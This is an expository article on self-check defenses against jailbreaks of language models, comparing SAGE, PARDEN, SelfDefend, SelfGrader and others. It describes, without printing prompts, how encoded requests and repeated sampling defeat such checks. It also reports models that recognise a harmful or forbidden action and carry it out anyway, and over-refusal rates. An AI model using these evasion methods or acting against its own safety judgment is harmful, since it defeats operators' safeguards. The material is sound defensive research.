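# Self-check defenses for language models, and how repeated attempts with encoded requests defeat them

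## Jailbreaks, refusals and the defenses placed in front of a model

A self-check defense protects a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, by asking a language model to judge whether a request is harmful before or during the answer. The answer depends on that judgment. The defense is easy to try because it uses abilities the model already has and often only adds a few paragraphs of text around the user's message. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reported that one such defense, SAGE, stopped 99% of attacks on average. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, got past SAGE on 15 to 67 of 100 test requests, depending on the model, by sending each request in disguise up to a hundred times. Both results can be true, and the explanation involves how a chat model produces an answer, how it comes to refuse, and how researchers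 count failures.

### How a chat model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) that uses a vocabulary of only four words, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 after the text "So long and thanks for".

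Always taking the likeliest token, called greedy decoding, tends to give generic and repetitive text. Most systems therefore sample, which means that they pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. The sampling temperature τ controls how random the pick is. The software divides each score u by τ before applying softmax:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

A low temperature stretches the differences between scores and a high one flattens them, as Jurafsky and Martin's four words show:

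| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Temperature zero is shorthand for greedy decoding. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ollama, a common tool for running open models, samples at temperature 0.8 by default. At ordinary settings, the same request sent twice can therefore get two different answers.

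Models learn to refuse during training, which Jurafsky and Martin describe in three stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning continues on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark the better of two responses, and training pushes the model toward it. In their example, the prompt asks how to embezzle money, the preferred response declines, and the rejected one starts to explain. Instruction tuning can also teach refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when refusals make up about 5% of the training examples, the model responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

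Training a model on examples of refusals can also make it refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training requests and removed the harm while keeping the rest of the wording, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of them. Giving ordinary harmless examples four fifths of the weight in training lowered the rate only to 71%. This suggests that the model learns to refuse partly in response to phrasing that happens to accompany harm.

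The same dependence on phrasing causes errors in the other direction. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical figures on igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered the request written in neutral engineering language and refused the blunter one. In response, OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 so that the reward was the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety. An unsafe answer therefore receives no reward, however innocent the request looks.

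Models sample refusals like any other text, so the same request can get different responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, twenty times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one type of response (refusal, partial help or full compliance). Across five random seeds, the type of response varied for 13% to 24% of requests at temperature 1 and for 5% to 12% at temperature 0. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 to floating-point effects in the hardware and noise in the labeling. Much of the overall variation came from copyright-related requests, 89% of which Larsen classed as unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none about self-harm.

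Higher temperatures make refusals even less reliable. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected the prompts that each of seven open models refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each at temperature 2. For 14.5% to 38% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and did not refuse. Temperature 2 is far above common defaults, and some of the refused prompts were harmless, so these percentages do not measure everyday risk. They do show that a model can refuse a prompt under greedy decoding and still answer it when sampled repeatedly at a high temperature.

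### Jailbreaks and the attacker who may try again

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safety training would have it refuse. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a transformation T. The attacker turns a harmful request P, which the model M would normally refuse, into a new prompt T(P), and the model responds with R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if R fulfills the intent of P. R is judged against the original request because T may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

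Two kinds of transformation matter most for self-checks. Encoding rewrites the request in another form, such as a programming task, while keeping its meaning. Surface variation makes small random changes to the characters, such as changing their capitalization or order, but leaves the request readable.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt will help. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the responses, but can learn from a refusal and revise the prompt, or send the same one again. Zhang and colleagues give the black-box attacker N attempts per request, and one success is enough. Anyone with access to a hosted chat model is in roughly the same position, though a real operator can close an account that sends a long run of refused requests.

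### How researchers score a defense

A test needs a list of harmful requests, an attack to apply to them and a judge (a model, a rule or a person) that decides whether each response counts as a success. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, one of the two lists that recur in this literature, as a set of 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions. The released version has 520, all generated by an uncensored language model, with a good deal of repetition among them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled AdvBench with two other benchmarks and dropped requests close in meaning, along with five that were out of scope. Only 360 of the 520 remained. Larsen compared wording instead of meaning and kept 491.

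Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the other list, *HarmBench*, by hand. It has 510 behaviors, 400 of them text and 110 involving an image. They started from the usage policies of four AI companies and covered seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. They also tried to include requests where a model would provide more than a search engine would, partly by adding specific context.

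*Intent Laundering* (2026) found that both AdvBench and HarmBench overuse words with obvious bad associations and state their malicious purpose openly, which people with harmful aims have reason to avoid. Larsen found a weak tendency for models to treat requests with such words more consistently. A benchmark full of them may therefore make a model's refusals, and perhaps a self-check's verdicts, look somewhat better than they are.

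The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack works. In HarmBench's notation, with N test cases x, a model f and a judge c that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, the rate for a behavior y is

(1/N) Σ c(f(x(i)), y)

Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding to save computation, so each test case gets a single response. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the judge that scores responses changes which attack looks strongest.

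Papers on defenses often report a defense success rate, but they define it differently. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who compared sixteen defenses, subtract the attack success rate from 100%. Xu and colleagues use the relative reduction, (α − α′)/α, where α is the attack success rate without the defense and α′ the rate with it. The two definitions can give very different results. In Mia and colleagues' tests on plainly worded harmful requests, the model Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful help 3.67% of the time with no defense and 1.01% of the time with Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions to the prompt. The first definition gives Self-Reminder a success rate of 99%, although the same calculation gives about 96% with no defense, so most of the 99% is due to the model itself. The second definition gives about 72%.

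A model can be good at refusing plain harmful requests and still be poor at resisting jailbreaks, which is why people add defenses. Mia and colleagues' undefended system failed 34% of the time on average against nine jailbreak methods applied to AdvBench requests, and 76% of the time against the strongest method.

### Three places to intervene

Retraining builds resistance into the model's parameters through further fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals, or on known attacks. It adds little computation per answer afterwards, and Xu and colleagues count it among the most common approaches. But the developer has to retrain each model separately, which takes computing power, expertise and data. Ding and colleagues add that retraining can reduce a model's general ability or make it forget things it had learned.

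A wrapper adds instructions around the user's request without changing the model. Self-Reminder is an early example. SAGE is a more elaborate one that instructs the target model, the one that answers the user, to judge the request first and respond based on that judgment. Because a wrapper is only text, an operator can use the same one with many models.

A gate is a separate classifier or model that blocks a request or passes it on. Llama Guard, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, is often used as one. A gate can also be placed after the target model to inspect its answer. Mazeika and colleagues note that relying only on a gate placed there is a problem because a jailbroken model may help its user get past it by encoding the answer.

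Operators who host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a reason to prefer wrappers and gates, because they can then replace one model with another without repeating any safety training. Zhang and colleagues describe input-side defenses as the safety layer that such deployments use in practice, because these defenses require neither access to the parameters nor retraining.

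Defenses that don't retrain the model can instead slow its responses or block harmless requests. In Mia and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM, which sends several randomly altered copies of each request, raised Qwen3.5-4B's response time more than elevenfold. Prompt Guard, a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model, rejected every request, harmful or harmless. On a combined score for security, usefulness and speed, the system with no added defense ranked third of seventeen with Qwen3.5-4B and second with Llama-3.1-8B. That score used plain harmful requests, so it understates any protection a defense gives against jailbreaks, but the rankings still suggest that a model's own training is hard to improve on.

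### The argument for self-checks

A self-check in a wrapper is meant to meet that standard with only some extra text. The argument for it has four premises.

1. Models recognize harmful requests better than they refuse them.
2. Asking for a judgment first carries that recognition into the answer.
3. This still works when the request arrives in encoded form.
4. A low success rate per attempt means safety against an attacker who keeps trying.

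If all four hold, an operator can protect a chat model from black-box attackers without touching its parameters.

Ding and colleagues found that models could often label a jailbreak prompt as harmful and yet comply when they received the same prompt as a request. This could hold for some models and attacks and fail for others. A wrapper like SAGE also depends on the model's judgment determining its answer. The same model writes both the verdict and the answer, token by token, and nothing outside the model forces the answer to follow from the verdict. A gate avoids this problem because ordinary software can act on its verdict.

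Encoded requests are harder to check because the model has to work out what the request is before it can judge it. Ding and colleagues recognized this problem. They instruct the model to look for harmful content inside innocent-looking tasks, and their tests include an attack that presents requests as code.

Readers who take a 99% defense success rate as a promise of safety are assuming the premise about persistence, which Ding and colleagues do not argue for. The rate is an average over attempts, and an attacker with a hundred tries needs only one to succeed. In a wrapper, the verdict is also sampled text, so each new try may bring a different verdict. The other three premises could all be true, in the sense that the self-check nearly always works, even if this one is false.

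## The forms a self-check can take

A self-check can be written as a rule. Let x be the request, y the target model's answer and J the verdict that a language model reaches, with 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "not harmful". The system's response R is then

R = y if J = 0, and R = r if J = 1

where r is whatever replaces the answer, usually a refusal. J can depend on x, on y or on both. Filters that block a request because its wording is statistically improbable fall outside this definition, since nobody asks a model for a judgment. A wrapper like SAGE fits it only loosely, because no software enforces the rule.

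### Four questions about a design

Published self-checks differ first in which model does the judging. It can be the target model itself, a second copy of it, or a different model, as in the DATDP defense. A second copy needs no new training, but it probably misses the same things the target does. A different model can be faster or better at judging, but it is an additional model to run.

Self-checks also differ in what the judge reads. A check on the request can stop it before the target writes anything, but the judge has to read the attacker's wording, including any disguise. A check on the finished answer lets the judge read the target's text, which is usually plainer, but the user has to wait for both the answer and the check. As a compromise, some designs check the answer before it is complete.

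Self-checks also differ in whether judging and answering happen in one generation, as in SAGE, or separately, so that software can act on the verdict.

Designs also differ in what they do after a "harmful" verdict. Most send a refusal the developer wrote in advance. Others discard part of the answer and let the model try again, or have the model write the refusal.

| Design | Who judges | What the judge reads | Judging and answering | After a "harmful" verdict |
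|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder (2023) | Target, if anyone | Request | One generation | No explicit verdict |
| Goal prioritization (2024) | Target | Request | One generation | Target refuses, as instructed |
| Intention analysis (2024) | Target | Request | Extra round before the answer | Target responds in light of the analysis |
| LLM Self Defense (2023) | Second copy or another model | Finished answer | Separate | Software withholds the answer |
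| PARDEN (2024) | Target, called again | Finished answer | Separate | User gets the failed repetition, usually a refusal |
| Progressive Self-Reflection (2025) | Target | Partial answer | Alternating | Software returns to an earlier point |
| SelfDefend (2024) | Second copy or another model | Request | Separate, in parallel | Refusal that quotes the harmful part |
| SelfGrader (2026) | Target, by default | Request | Separate, before the answer | Fixed refusal |
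| NeMo Guardrails self-check | Main model or another | Request, answer or both | Separate | Fixed refusal |

### Reminders and instructions in the prompt

Self-Reminder is a borderline case because its safety instructions never ask for a verdict, so any judgment happens inside the model, where software can't read it. It is still a useful baseline, since a defense that asks for a verdict should do better than a plain reminder. Mia and colleagues tested it against nine jailbreak methods, using 50 AdvBench requests and Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024. Self-Reminder lowered the average attack success rate from 34% to 6.4%, or 29 successes in 450 cases.

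Goal prioritization adds instructions that rank safety above helpfulness, and it can have the model reason about safety before it answers. It let 28 of the 450 cases through, one fewer than the reminder. Intention analysis uses an extra round to have the model work out what the user really wants before it responds. It let 19 through. A defense that Mia and colleagues call Self Eval did much worse than the reminder, letting 80 through (17.8%). Asking a model to evaluate something is evidently not enough by itself to improve on a reminder to be careful.

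Success rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. CodeChameleon disguises a request as an encrypted programming task, which makes it the closest of the nine to the encoded requests that later defeated SAGE. It succeeded 62% of the time with no defense, 18% with Self-Reminder, 16% with intention analysis and 4% with goal prioritization. Each attack had only 50 requests, so one request changes the success rate by two percentage points. Even so, goal prioritization did much better against this attack than intention analysis, which had the better average.

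### Judging the finished answer

The simplest way to separate the verdict from the answer is to check the answer after it is written. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) does this with two model calls. The target model first answers the request. Software then places the answer in a new prompt and asks a second instance, which can be the same model or a different one, whether the text is harmful. This prompt leaves out the user's request, so the wording that got past the target model cannot directly affect the verdict.

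Phute and colleagues tested the idea on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. When the question came after the text, each model caught 98% of its own harmful answers. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms, and Llama 2 flagged 9% of its harmless answers. When the question came before the text, Llama 2's false alarms rose to 42% and included an explanation of how to open a spreadsheet. Llama 2 flagged even more of GPT-3.5's harmless answers, 80% with the question first and 38% with the question last. Both models detected the harmful texts almost every time, so the order of the prompt mainly affected false alarms.

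Phute and colleagues concluded from these early results that the method reduced attack success to virtually zero. That conclusion rests on a judge catching 49 out of 50 answers, and for Llama 2 they had picked the answers by hand for being explicitly harmful. They also sorted the judges' replies into "yes" and "no" by hand, because Llama 2 didn't always reply in the requested form. The experiment shows that models of that time could recognize blatant harm in a finished text, but it gives little evidence about whether they could recognize harm in disguised answers.

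In *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) proposed that the false alarms occur because a direct question about harm is an unfamiliar task for the model. Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, not to sort texts into two categories. PARDEN instead asks the model to repeat its own answer, with a few examples of repetition in the prompt. A safety-trained model will usually copy a harmless text and refuse to copy a harmful one.

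Software turns the result into a verdict by comparing the two texts. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share, with 1 for a perfect match. For a threshold t, the rule is

J = 1 if BLEU(y, repeat(y)) < t, and J = 0 otherwise

Repetitions of harmless answers scored 0.95 on average, and repetitions of harmful answers scored about 0.44. A higher threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

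For the main test, the team collected 484 harmful answers that Llama 2 gave to AdvBench requests and 552 harmless answers to ordinary instructions. The published attack they started with had worked on only 60 of the 520 AdvBench requests, so they obtained most of the harmful answers by writing each answer's opening words for the model. With both PARDEN and the direct question set to catch 90% of the harmful answers, PARDEN blocked 2.0% of the harmless answers and the direct question blocked 24.8%. The comparison supports their explanation, at least for Llama 2.

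PARDEN needs a model that already refuses harmful requests. With Mistral-7B, which had little safety training, the setting that caught 90% of harmful answers also blocked every harmless one. Even safety-trained models missed some texts that are harmful only because of their purpose, such as fake product reviews. A judge that is given only the answer can't distinguish a fake review from a real one. Including the request might not help, because the user could lie about the purpose.

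Repeating a long answer doubles the work, but the model doesn't have to repeat all of it. Stopping after 60 tokens gave slightly better detection than repeating the whole answer, because small copying errors build up in long texts.

### Interrupting the answer

A finished answer may be late to start checking. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, point to earlier findings that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Once a model has begun to comply, it tends to carry on. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, therefore checks the answer as the model writes it:

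1. The model writes 32 tokens.
2. Software adds a sentence that asks whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, and compares the probabilities of those two words as the next token.
3. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the software removes the added sentence and the model continues.
4. If "harmful" is more likely, the software goes back to the last point that passed a check. The model writes a new continuation from there, or the software substitutes a safe response.

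The method's verdict doesn't depend on which word the software samples, but it requires access to token probabilities, which open models provide and many hosted ones don't.

Phan and colleagues tested it on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, after writing the beginning of a harmful answer for the model. When checks continued to the end of the response, the attack success rate fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 44.4% to 3.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single check lowered Llama's rate to 11.1%. Scores on summarizing conversations and on school mathematics hardly changed.

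The method suits this situation best, since the model has already begun a harmful answer and a check can stop it. Disguised requests were harder to block. CodeChameleon succeeded against Llama 96.4% of the time without the defense and 60.5% with it. The success rate of an attack that presents requests as language games fell from 88.6% to 46.2%. Phan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the model's judgment, because the check can only catch what the model would label as harmful. The model may not recognize an answer inside a programming task as harmful, even halfway through.

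More frequent checks stop more attacks but take longer. In one comparison, attack success was 3.2% with a check after every token, 4.7% with one every 16 tokens and 10.8% with one every 256. Processing 100 harmless conversations took 507, 155 and 137 seconds respectively. Checking every 16 tokens gives most of the benefit for little extra time, and checking every token is hard to justify. Phan and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate from the request how many checks it needs. In another test on Llama, this method reduced attack success to 8% and took about 4,000 seconds, compared with 10% and 4,822 seconds for a fixed single check.

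### Judging the request separately

A check on the request can run while the target model is answering it. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) borrows this idea from shadow stacks, which protect ordinary software against memory-overflow attacks. SelfDefend sends each request to both the target model and a second, "shadow" model. The target starts answering, but the software holds back the text while the shadow model examines the request without answering it. If the shadow model outputs "No", meaning no problem, the software releases the answer. If it finds something harmful, the user gets a refusal that quotes the harmful part.

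SelfDefend has two versions of its check. In the direct version, the shadow model must pick out any part of the request that breaks its safety policy. In the intent version, it must summarize what the user wants in one sentence and then give a verdict on that summary. The intent prompt includes two worked examples.

Wang and colleagues used ten sets of attacks: 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, and eight attack methods applied to 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. On average, GPT-4 failed 31.5% of the time without a check and 5.0% with the direct check. GPT-3.5 failed 65.5% of the time without a check, 59.8% with the direct check, and 23.6% with the intent check. The weaker model apparently had to spell out the purpose of a request before it could judge the request, whereas GPT-4 did slightly better without that step.

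These are again historical results, and the scoring was crude. For every set except the Bengali prompts, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response lacked a standard refusal phrase, so useless answers counted as successes. One attack, which splits a request into innocent-looking pieces, still worked on GPT-3.5 71% of the time with the intent check, compared with 78% without it.

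The results on Bengali prompts show that a mediocre judge can still help. GPT-4 on its own gave harmful answers to 7.6% of these prompts, and the direct check with GPT-4 let through 14.2%, but only 1.2% got past both. The two instances were copies of the same model, but they made different mistakes because one was answering and the other was checking for harm.

Running the two in parallel also avoids most of the delay. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt, more than 95% of harmless requests took no extra time. The effect on harmless requests was also small. With the direct check, GPT-4 answered 94.6% of 805 ordinary instructions, down from 97.3%. To avoid paying for GPT-4 as a judge, Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on GPT-4's verdicts. This cut the longest average delay under attack from 1.56 to 0.39 seconds.

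SelfDefend still relies on the words the shadow model writes, and sampled words can vary from one attempt to the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, removed this source of variation by reading the model's token scores directly. Their method asks the model, by default the target itself, to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 100. The model never has to write a grade. Software takes the scores for the 101 number tokens, converts them into probabilities and computes the average grade:

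s⁺ = Σ v · p⁺(v), for v from 0 to 100

A second prompt asks how harmless the request is, which gives s⁻ in the same way. The final score combines the two:

s = ½ s⁺ + ½ (100 − s⁻)

Suppose the model's average grade is 74 for malice and 10 for harmlessness. The final score is then ½ · 74 + ½ · (100 − 10) = 82, and the software blocks the request because the score is above 50. The software calculates each average from only the 20 most likely grades, so that improbable ones can't shift it.

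Both of SelfGrader's questions matter. Without the question about harmlessness, it blocked 29.3% of harmless requests, up from 1.9%. Without the question about malice, it let 48.5% of attack prompts pass. Its prompts also contain graded example requests. Removing these let 70.3% of attack prompts pass, so a model evidently needs examples to use a scale from 0 to 100 well.

The main test used six attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model resisted most of them unaided, with an average attack success rate of 10.0%, so the share of attack prompts that got past the check is more informative. It was 2.5% for SelfGrader, 29.6% for SelfDefend with the intent prompt and 43.7% for SelfDefend with the direct prompt. SelfGrader's results were identical in four runs with different random seeds, while SelfDefend's varied. Resending an unchanged request should therefore not change SelfGrader's verdict,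 although rewording it can still change the score. None of the six attacks is built around presenting a request as a programming task, so the test does not measure how reliable the grades are on encoded requests.

SelfGrader's check took 0.77 seconds on average, compared with 1.73 seconds for SelfDefend's direct check and 5.35 seconds for its intent check. These appear to be running times for the check alone. They are consistent with the near-zero delays that Wang and colleagues reported, because SelfDefend runs its check while the target model generates its response.

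### A self-check in deployed software

Developers can add self-checks to their applications with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling what a chat system accepts and says. The toolkit's documentation page *LLM Self-Check* describes separate checks for requests and answers. The check on requests puts the user's message into a prompt and asks a model whether to block it. If the model answers "yes", the system sends a fixed refusal and stops; if it answers "no", the message goes through. The check on answers works the same way. An operator can use either check or both, and can run them on a smaller model than the one that answers the user. An operator can also run several checks in a row, each with its own question, and the process ends as soon as one of them results in a block.

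Software enforces the verdict here, but NVIDIA cautions that performance still depends strongly on how well the judging model follows the checking prompt. It recommends a purpose-built safety model where the judging model doesn't follow the prompt reliably, and describes its sample prompts as a starting point that needs further evaluation before production use.

The longer sample prompt for checking requests lists reasons to block a message, including garbled language and any code. These two rules would stop many encoded requests and surface variations if the model applied them, but a company that offers a coding assistant could hardly use the rule about code. Whoever writes the checking prompt has to decide how many ordinary requests they are willing to block.

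When the judge is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it replies, it can reach its token limit before it gives a verdict. By default, the toolkit treats a missing verdict as "harmful" and blocks the message, so setting the limit too low causes over-refusal.

### Over-refusal and delay

The designs above were tested with different models, attacks and scoring rules, so their headline results are hard to compare. Mia and colleagues ran several of them under the same conditions. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success is averaged over the nine jailbreak methods, and over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark that the system wholly or partly refused.

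| Defense | Attack success | Over-refusal | Total response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 s |
| Self Eval | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 s |
| Goal prioritization | 6.2% | 17.6% | 14.3 s |
| PARDEN | 5.3% | 17.6% | 123.3 s |
| Intention analysis | 4.2% | 32.4% | 15.7 s |

Intention analysis stopped the most attacks but also refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. Self Eval stopped the fewest attacks and refused the fewest harmless prompts. These defenses may therefore work partly by making the model more cautious about everything, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The pattern isn't perfect, since goal prioritization and PARDEN each stopped slightly more attacks than Self-Reminder while refusing slightly fewer harmless prompts.

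Over-refusal also depends on the model. With Qwen3.5-4B, Self-Reminder raised it only from 2.4% to 4.8%, while intention analysis raised it to 23.2%. An operator who measured how much Self-Reminder increases over-refusal on one of these models would be misled about the other.

Most of the delays on Llama look small partly because a separate model spent about 8.6 seconds of each total time deciding whether to use a tool. The final response alone took 4.3 seconds without a defense and 6.4 seconds with intention analysis, about 50% longer. Goal prioritization added less than a second but more than tripled the number of tokens, which raises the cost for anyone who pays by the token. On Qwen3.5-4B, which writes out its reasoning, intention analysis raised the total time from 72 to 165 seconds.

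PARDEN's results call for more caution. Its ninefold delay on Llama is surprising because the method can stop after 60 tokens. On Qwen3.5-4B, it refused half of the harmless prompts, and harmful help on plainly worded requests rose from 3.7% to 44.3%. A check that can only withhold answers should not make a model more harmful. Most likely, something in the implementation didn't suit that model, so the figures are probably weak evidence about repetition as a way of checking.

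The time a self-check adds and how late it runs matter more when a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in several steps. Mia and colleagues also tested Self Eval against TRACE, an attack that breaks a harmful task into parts and targets the agent's planning. The share of harmful final responses fell from 11.5% to zero. But 94% of the plans were still unsafe, about the same as without the defense, and the average time per task rose from 122 to 503 seconds. A check that acts only on the final response can't undo tool calls the agent has already made.

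## SAGE and the gap between recognizing and refusing

SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement) grew out of a comparison by Ding and colleagues at Nanjing University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan. They measured how often models labeled disguised harmful requests as harmful when asked, and how often the models resisted the same requests when they had to respond. Llama-3.1-8B recognized 100% of one set but resisted only 34%. Qwen2.5-7B recognized 84% of another set and resisted 8%.

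Llama recognized every request in its set, including the 66% that it failed to resist. Qwen recognized but still failed to resist at least 84 − 8 = 76% of the set. So an inability to identify harm when asked can't explain most of these failures.

### How general the gap is

The recognition rates are measured only on harmful requests, so a model that calls everything harmful would score 100%. Llama 2 showed some of this tendency in Phute and colleagues' early tests. A high recognition rate is useful for a self-check only if the same model also clears harmless requests.

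*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, measured the gap on seven models. It disguised 500 requests with ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a request and places it inside a harmless-looking task. Qwen2.5-72B labeled all of them as harmful but resisted only 21%, so it had much the same problem as Qwen2.5-7B, a model a tenth of its size.

The follow-up also gives enough detail to check whether the gap appears across different attacks. It covers two models and 480 prompts, 120 for each of four attacks. For each model it reports how often the model labeled a request as harmful and still gave harmful help, and how often the model missed the harm but responded safely anyway. The recognition rate follows from these figures:

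recognized = resisted − missed but safe + recognized but harmful

| Model | Resisted | Missed but safe | Recognized but harmful | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 15% | 21% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 6% | 62% | 75% |

The premise that models recognize harmful requests better than they refuse them holds by a wide margin for Qwen but by only six percentage points for Llama. In 15% of cases, Llama responded safely to a request it had failed to label as harmful.

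The attacks explain much of this. ReNeLLM succeeded against Llama 60% of the time and CodeAttack, which presents a request as code, 72% of the time. The other two attacks each succeeded 2% of the time, so better use of the model's judgment could prevent almost no failures there. Scoring also matters. Lists of refusal phrases can misclassify responses, such as one that opens with an apology and then helps, so Ding, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge them. The 34% and the 66% for Llama come from different attacks and different tests, so the gap is better understood as specific to a model and an attack than as a fixed property of the model.

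A response that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) rewrote 200 harmful requests in three ways that kept their meaning: Arabic in Latin letters, Hindi in Latin letters, and English with digits in place of some letters. On average, ten open models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% of the same requests in Latin letters. However, 64.2% of the responses to the Arabic requests in Latin letters were off topic, and only 1.0% of all 12,000 responses in the study contained specific harmful content.

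To test whether the models could understand the rewritten requests, Bin Safi showed each model a request with four possible meanings and read the probabilities of the four answer letters, without letting the model write a response. Qwen3-4B identified the meaning of the romanized Arabic 78.5% of the time but refused only 5% of those requests. Across the models, requests whose meaning the model could identify were about twice as likely to be refused as the others, but the models still didn't refuse 82% of them.

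When Bin Safi asked the models to decode a request first and then answer their own decoding, refusals increased in eleven of fifteen combinations of model and script. This intermediate step closed up to 79% of the gap, and it worked better where the model decoded the text more accurately. The result is good independent support for the general idea behind SAGE, although none of these rewritings is as elaborate as a programming task.

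### One generation for the judgment and the answer

SAGE consists of two modules, both written as instructions to the target model. In the analysis module, the model checks the request's meaning for stated or implied harmful content. It also checks the task's structure, because an attacker can place a harmful request inside a translation exercise or a piece of code. The later judging instructions in *SDGO* spell out the same two checks, and tell the model to break nested requests into their components and pay particular attention to code.

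The response module connects the analysis to the reply by instructing the model to refuse if it finds harm and to help otherwise.

If A is the analysis instruction, B is the response instruction and x is the user's request, SAGE's response is

R = M(A ⊕ B ⊕ x)

where M is the target model and ⊕ means joining pieces of text into one prompt. The formula contains only one call to one model, so a single sequence of tokens has to carry both the judgment and the answer.

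This creates two ways to fail. The model may judge a harmful request to be harmless, or it may judge correctly and help anyway. With J = 1 for a "harmful" verdict, as before, the probability of harmful help is

P(harm) = P(J = 0) · P(harm | J = 0) + P(J = 1) · P(harm | J = 1)

Suppose a model's verdict is correct 98% of the time, and the model gives harmful help in 90% of the cases where the verdict is wrong and 1% of the cases where it is right. It then gives harmful help in 0.02 · 0.90 + 0.98 · 0.01, or about 2.8%, of all cases. A gate with the same verdicts would remove the second term and reduce the total to 1.8%. The gate's advantage depends entirely on how often the model gives harmful help after a correct verdict.

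Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied this kind of failure in agents. They described a simulated workspace to three open models and asked either whether a proposed action should be allowed or what the model would do next. In 60 test scenarios, the proposed action was possible but broke the stated rules. In 16 of them, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it. Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

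Chen and colleagues then changed the internal activity that drives the models' judgment. These changes could push the judgment strongly toward "block", but they had little effect on the choice of action. The effect was 1.0% to 3.6% of that produced by equally strong changes aimed directly at the choice. Supplying the word "block" in the prompt, however, strongly changed the preference for the forbidden action in all three models. The researchers suggest that the text of a judgment acts as new input to the later choice, even though the internal state that produced the judgment has little influence on that choice.

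That is more encouraging for self-checks that have the model write its verdict before it answers than for designs that only ask it to think about safety and leave the result implicit. But the percentages don't transfer directly to jailbreaks, because the scenarios involved workplace rules about matters such as consent and access, and the models chose between short tool calls.

Training experiments also suggest that better recognition doesn't automatically produce better refusals. Ding, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,520 examples of correctly labeling harmful requests. Afterward, the average success rate of four attacks fell only from 51% to 46%, and CodeAttack's rose from 72% to 80%.

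Their own method, SDGO, instead has the model label both the request and its response, and rewards it when the response suits the request. If the model labels a request as harmful, a safe response earns 1 point and a harmful one loses 1 point. On the 480 prompts, SDGO lowered attack success from 81% to 0% for Qwen and from 34% to 0% for Llama. Training had included the same four attack methods, but two attacks that were new to Qwen also succeeded only 4% and 0% of the time. The model's judgment can evidently improve its answers if something links the two. SDGO creates that link by changing the model's parameters, while SAGE has to create it with instructions every time.

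### Results on six models

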